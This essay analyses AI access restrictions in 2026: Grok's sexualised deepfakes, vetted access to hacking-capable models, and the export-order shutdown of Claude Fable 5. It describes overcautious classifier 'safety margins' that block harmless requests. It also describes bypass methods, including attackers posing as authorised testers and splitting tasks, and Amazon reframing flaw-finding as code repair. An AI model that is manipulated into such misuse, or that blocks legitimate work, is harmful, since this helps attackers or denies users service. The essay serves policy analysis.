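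The volume was extraordinary by any of these counts. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos were generally more explicit than a bikini picture, but users had to seek them out, whereas Grok posted its images where the victim and her friends could see them.

### xAI's restrictions

On 8 January, X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, whom the company could in theory identify more easily. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that this was unconvincing because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. Futurism reported that Grok's website still generated explicit images for free.

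On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to Malwarebytes' summary, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and in 31 of those cases the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. The tests were too small and too deliberately provocative to measure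 ordinary use, but they show that better safeguards were available.

The restrictions reduced the number of such images posted on X, according to Social Media Today. But in June 2026, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some of them made without the subject's consent. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the abuse moved from public posts on X to private use of the app and website.

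Because xAI hosted Grok, it could have stopped the abuse at once, but it took two weeks to impose even partial limits. Delay was probably in its commercial interest. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, although he didn't mention the images. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Zittrain expected customers to demand more control after abuse, but here the abuse attracted many customers, and most of the pressure came from victims and governments.

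### Governments and app stores

Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 11 January, and the Philippines soon followed. All three restored access within about three weeks, after assurances from the company. A national block is blunt because it also stops harmless uses, such as writing an email, but the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came before X's broader restrictions and may have hastened them.

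Other regulators were slower. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened an inquiry on 26 January but had not reached a decision by early December, Vergnolle writes. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok. In June, Canada's privacy regulator found that Grok had broken privacy law (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*).

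Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores in January. Neither did so that month, although Apple had removed ICEBlock at the Justice Department's request three months earlier. Both companies did remove some smaller "nudify" apps, made mainly to undress people in photos, after a watchdog group found dozens in their stores. Their control over apps therefore did not guarantee that they would use it against a large and powerful company.

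xAI has tried to put the blame on users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as described by Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. In November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. The courts have not decided either case.

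### What the laws forbid

Legislators have mostly targeted what people do with these images, and more recently the tools sold for making them.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Target |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025 | Bans knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including fakes; since May 2026, platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Publication |
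| British offence, in force since early 2026 | Bans creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one | Creation |
| EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026 | Bans supplying certain tools that make intimate deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and using AI systems for that purpose | Tool and use |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) comes closest to regulating models, but it expressly allows companies to develop the underlying ability to generate such images. It bans supplying a system that is intended to make the forbidden material. It also bans supplying a system without reasonable safeguards if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or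 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

For adults, the ban covers realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit acts. It leaves out partial nudity that doesn't reveal those parts, so many of the Grok bikini pictures that caused the outcry in January would be legal under it. Legislators had reason to draw the line there, because a broader ban could catch swimwear advertisements and virtual fitting rooms. The Take It Down Act has a similar limit.

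Enforcement may be uneven too. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The ban is hardest to apply to downloadable models. If someone needs an add-on file to make a model produce fake nudes, a court will have to decide whether loading that file is a significant technical modification. The regulation requires suppliers to take reasonable corrective measures when people get round safeguards, taking into account how they released the system, including as open source. Stability AI could publish a safer version, but it couldn't recall the copies of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded in 2022. The EU's AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its rules for users, so mainly national criminal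 law covers people who make deepfakes at home.

Nobody has reliably measured whether these restrictions together reduced abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Video generators improved greatly that year, so the restrictions on Civitai may still have helped, but the increase suggests they were much too narrow to offset what better models made possible.

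## Vetted access to models that find software flaws

xAI restricted Grok only after users had made millions of sexualised images. Anthropic and OpenAI moved earlier with models that can break into computers, limiting the strongest ones to approved organisations before any publicly known attack with them. Such models are hard to restrict cleanly, because a defender who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to use it both have to find it first.

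### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers had already misused weaker models. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

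The attackers got past Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms doing authorised tests. They also split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) and using it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as new discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

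Outside experts most doubted Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses involved, which other security teams could have used to check the account or search their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published such models, so he had an interest too. The percentage also measures the amount of work, not its difficulty, and people still chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude.

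Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days, improved its detection and kept Claude on general sale, arguing that defenders needed the same abilities. About five months after that report, it placed much tighter restrictions on a model that no outsider had yet misused.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

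Anthropic described flaws in three software projects whose maintainers had already fixed them. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, Mythos Preview combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

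Anthropic offered the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also took part. Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by WaveSpeedAI. Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source projects, and agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

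By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement gives no count of fixes and describes checking, reporting and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. A known but unfixed flaw leaves users as exposed as before, and more exposed if news of it spreads.

The safeguards that Anthropic planned for its next public Claude Opus model come closer to a lockdown than its withholding of Mythos Preview, which was not one. They would block some cybersecurity requests, and professionals whose legitimate work they interrupted could apply to a Cyber Verification Program. Security researchers would then need approval for some help that they could previously request without it.

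Anthropic may also have limited Mythos Preview because of the cost of running it. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which suggests that the model was expensive to run. But a high price would have limited demand without any vetting, so cost doesn't explain why Anthropic chose the customers itself.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

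Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some security specialists thought the alarm was overblown. The research group Epoch AI then collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reaches different conclusions about finding flaws and writing exploits for them.

Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to write exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.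 The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it in ten.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Glasswing's $100 million in credits became available at the same time, so the increase may partly reflect much more searching. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is probably easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

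Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before. That is a fair verdict on curl, but it is weak evidence about less thoroughly checked software, because curl's maintainers had already fixed flaws that earlier tools found.

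Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real. So by restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to write exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. A maintainer can often fix a flaw without knowing how to attack it. But small teams with hundreds of reports to sort would benefit most from a tool that proves which ones matter, and they were the least likely to be invited to use the model.

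### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI gave more people access and relied more on verifying their identities. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it on 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), users who pass stronger verification get more powerful abilities, up to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the identity check requires users to photograph a government identity document, which a company called Persona processes.

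| Level in April 2026 | What the user must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Nothing beyond the usual sign-up | General models with their normal safeguards |
| Verified individual | A government identity document | The same models, with fewer interruptions to security work |
| Company team | A request through an OpenAI representative | Trusted access for the team |
| Highest tier | Further proof of being a defender, and a separate application | GPT-5.4-Cyber |

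OpenAI said it wanted to "democratize access", but Willison pointed out that the best tools still required an extra application form, which made the scheme seem more like Anthropic's than it sounded.

Like Google's verification of Android developers, these identity checks don't reveal what someone intends to do. Still, they would have made the 2025 espionage campaign harder, since those attackers only had to tell Claude that they worked for security firms. OpenAI also wanted to see how customers used the model. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports limits on access through other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose. A security firm that promises its clients confidentiality may therefore have to choose between keeping that promise and using the best model.

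### The June executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes a process in which developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests for deciding which models the process covers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly rejects any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

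An earlier draft of the order had allowed the government more time for review. The Washington Times (2026) says companies reportedly feared that a long review would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety tests. Press reports attributed the opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and said OpenAI supported the order.

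OpenAI soon became the first example of what "voluntary" meant in practice. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model, and limited it to a small group of customers at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the participants' names with the government, but The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had individually approved roughly 20 partners. In a memo to staff quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate*, Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

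A government that receives a list of customers can object to a name on it, but one that approves each customer is running a licensing scheme, even if the order says it doesn't create one. Such a scheme resembles Zittrain's "license to code", except that it covers a program's users and not its author. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but that would have looked risky because an export order had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier that month.

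Nobody had reported any misuse of Sol, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used it. Officials were presumably worried about its ability. OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some components of an exploit, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged Sol to be below the "critical" level in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI also used safety classifiers that could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation.

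OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected publicly, saying that government control of access shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders and foreign partners. It told Fortune (2026) that the limited release was transitional because the framework that the executive order promised did not exist yet. OpenAI released Sol to the public in July, so the government's list lasted about five weeks at most, but the classifiers and extra checks for sensitive security work remained.

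### Access rules by December 2026

Anthropic opened the general abilities of its strongest models to the public but kept their hacking abilities, which had made the Mythos class famous, for vetted partners. On 9 June it launched two models of that class, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, without the same restrictions, for the partners. An Anthropic manager told Reuters, in remarks carried by teiss, that if a student asked Fable 5 to find flaws in a piece of software, the request would go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

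The vetted group grew quickly. Glasswing added about 150 organisations on 2 June, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to widen the company's Cyber Verification Program, which until then had covered only Opus and Sonnet models. The company also offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that eligible business customers could also use Mythos 5 to scan code they had authorised it to examine.

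On 6 October Anthropic reorganised the programme into three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that fits their work. All three give access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and block fewer requests. Glasswing's members moved into the Specialized Access tier. The newest version of Mythos, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also available only to vetted organisations.

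In six months Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organisations itself to taking applications, which is a substantial loosening. But it kept the checks, and has limited each new Mythos model to users who pass them. This partial reopening differs from the steady move toward closure that Zittrain described.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers found bugs in it that looked worrying but impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the researchers turned a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks. Some weeks later, Google's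 Wiz team independently found the two PHP flaws at issue, using Sol and Gemini 4 Argon among other tools. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on almost any PHP server without a password.

OpenAI and its partners spent about two months preparing fixes and protections with PHP's maintainers. Then details leaked and the maintainers had to publish the patches early, on 21 October, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). European and British cybersecurity agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out.

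The damage was much smaller than people had feared. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. Whittaker concluded at the end of October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

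The emergency fits poorly with the argument for tighter vetting. Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). If Sol had been limited to approved firms, Calif would probably have been approved, but whoever leaked the details might have been too. Vetting also does not help get a patch onto millions of servers. OpenAI took the emergency as evidence that more defenders need AI, and sooner, and pointed to the $1 billion in subsidised access and support it had committed in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* on 3 September. Anthropic's three tiers also predate the patches, so they were not a response to them.

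On the other hand, PHP's maintainers had known about some of these bugs for two years and considered them harmless, until people using a public model showed otherwise. Attackers can go through old bug reports in the same way.

### Who gets the head start

The best argument for giving a few organisations early access is that one patch can protect everyone who installs it. A hospital that uses Windows benefits when Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, even if the hospital has no access to Mythos. Anthropic estimates that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so it makes sense to start with them. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted the most widely used software fixed by then.

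That argument holds for shared software but is much weaker for everything else. Microsoft's access to Mythos doesn't cover a hospital's own programs, old equipment or badly configured networks. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, it had admitted about 200, or at most one for every thousand.

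Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. Several of Glasswing's launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early access to the strongest model could give them an advantage over smaller rivals. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how fairly it chose them.

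Foreign institutions had less access at first, since all eleven launch partners were American. The June group came from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. This weakens the complaint about exclusion, but events that month supported the complaint that even an approved foreign agency depended on decisions in Washington, where officials were choosing Sol's first customers.

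OpenAI argued that frontier defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". The principle is reasonable, though it also helps OpenAI promote its own, larger programme. Leaving defenders out does more harm as attackers find other ways to get similar tools. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could reserve such abilities for well-meaning users. If that is right, a small hospital still waiting for approval is worse off than it would have been in April, because vetting now holds back the hospital more than it holds back attackers.

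## The shutdown and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block the model's hacking abilities. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, which Anthropic loosened in stages until November.

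### Safety classifiers and the safety margin

Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged something, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, using "dual use" for work that helps both attackers and defenders.

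| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by attacking it, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
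| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, investigating an attack | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". The margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because someone who tricks the classifier slightly will usually reach only a harmless task that the margin was blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

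At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The two figures are compatible, since benchmark tasks are harder and more technical than most sessions.

Anthropic at first hid one safeguard from users, which made Fable give worse answers to some questions about building powerful AI models. On 11 June the company apologised and promised a visible fallback, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly because users can't probe it. That is true, but being unable to probe a safeguard also makes it hard to trust. Three months later, American security agencies recommended much the same practice against suspected distillers.

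Anthropic never claimed that Fable was unbreakable. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of harmful abilities, and didn't find one. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable and the rest contained only public information.

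### Amazon's report and the export order

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a different way around the safeguards. Fable refused to review code for security flaws, but it did much of the same work when they presented the task as ordinary repair. It found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. It is unclear why Amazon ran the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

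Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said nobody had objected.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a national security threat they did not describe. President Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users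 had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The Commerce Department had imposed an export licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The congressional letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) described this as apparently a significant new use of the law. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered customers abroad, foreigners living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees.

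Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. Its other models stayed available. A company that had collected every user's passport details could have kept serving Americans, so orders like this give AI companies a reason to demand identity documents from ordinary users.

According to Nolan, the shutdown was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. It is also the clearest lockdown among the AI cases, because people lost a tool they had been using that afternoon.

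### How serious was the bypass?

Officials feared that hostile users would get past Fable's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of the underlying model. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, and the government issued the order reluctantly.

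Anthropic replied that Amazon had shown nothing unique to Fable. It tested other models on the same code and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

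Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with published flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves. They also needed several manual steps to turn Fable's repairs into scripts that tested them. She argued that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and that any attempt to remove this ability would make the model worse at defence.

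Moussouris is right that nobody can cleanly separate repair from discovery. But as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, this also weakens her argument, because an attacker could use the same method to look for flaws. Anthropic's comparison is also incomplete, because even if weaker models can match Fable on known or planted flaws, that doesn't show what the same wording would get from Fable on difficult code where those models fail. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports no test on such code, though that would have been the most useful test.

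Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June. They said Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take the models away from defenders while adversaries advanced.

That fairly describes what Amazon had got out of Fable, but it is less convincing about Mythos, which Epoch AI had measured as ahead in writing exploits. Anthropic also said Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. The signatories' expertise counts for less because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report.

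### Misuse or the possibility of misuse?

The government was almost certainly responding to possible misuse. Anthropic said nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and the people who found this one were testers. The only suggestion of real misuse came from Semafor, which reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the same bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

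Acting early can still be reasonable. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using one of the strongest hacking tools in existence, and Amazon had bypassed one of them within two days of the release. Officials couldn't be sure overnight that the same method wouldn't get past more of them. If it did, losing Fable for a few weeks would have been a minor harm by comparison.

But the order did not address that fear well. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to vetted partners and with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's classifiers changed little about the danger from Mythos 5. A short pause for everyone, which officials say they requested first, would have made more sense.

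Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. This objection seems right. The company still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process.

Politics may have made the response harsher. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Sacks denied any connection. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have contributed to the order. Still, the calls from Amazon and other companies suggest that the alarm was genuine, especially since Amazon had money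 to lose if Anthropic suffered.

The closest precedent among the older cases is Sony's removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3, which also followed a demonstration by a skilled outsider. But Sony was protecting its own revenue, while Anthropic opposed the change it had to make. Customers had no part in either decision. As with ICEBlock, the government used a company's control over its product without widespread abuse beforehand.

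### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the restricted model, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set out the conditions in a letter. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

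Anthropic's own list is more detailed. The company promised officials expanded early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to send it reports on threats before publishing them. It offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

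Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, and some followed from the executive order of 2 June. The promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic would find it hard to withdraw them while Lutnick can bring back the controls. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

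Foreign partners waited longer for access than American ones. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only American organisations could use it, and the company was still coordinating with the government about access for foreign organisations.

### The cost of the new classifier

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

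The security gain was probably small. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. An attacker using Amazon's technique might therefore get much the same help from that model.

When attackers are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks more honest people than attackers. Suppose Fable receives 10 million requests about code in a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 honest ones. The table compares two imaginary classifiers, the second stricter than the first.

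| Assumed accuracy | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 1% of honest ones | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| Catches 99.9% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 2% of honest ones | 999 | 1 | 199,980 |

The first classifier blocks about 101 harmless requests for every harmful one. In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, and a classifier catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, it blocks *f*(1 − *p*) / (*cp*) harmless requests for each harmful one. When *p* is tiny, this ratio can be large even if *f* is small.

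The stricter classifier stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 99,990 more requests from honest users, or 11,110 for each additional harmful request it stops. That could be worthwhile if each of the nine would have helped someone shut down a hospital, because an honest user loses only some time and gets an answer from a weaker model. It isn't worthwhile if the nine attackers could get the same answer from Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7.

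The table also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. They would also leave about 99 flagged requests on the account, which is why Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns over time as well as blocking individual requests. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that works once will probably work again.

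### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute in June was hard to settle partly because AI companies and officials had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.)

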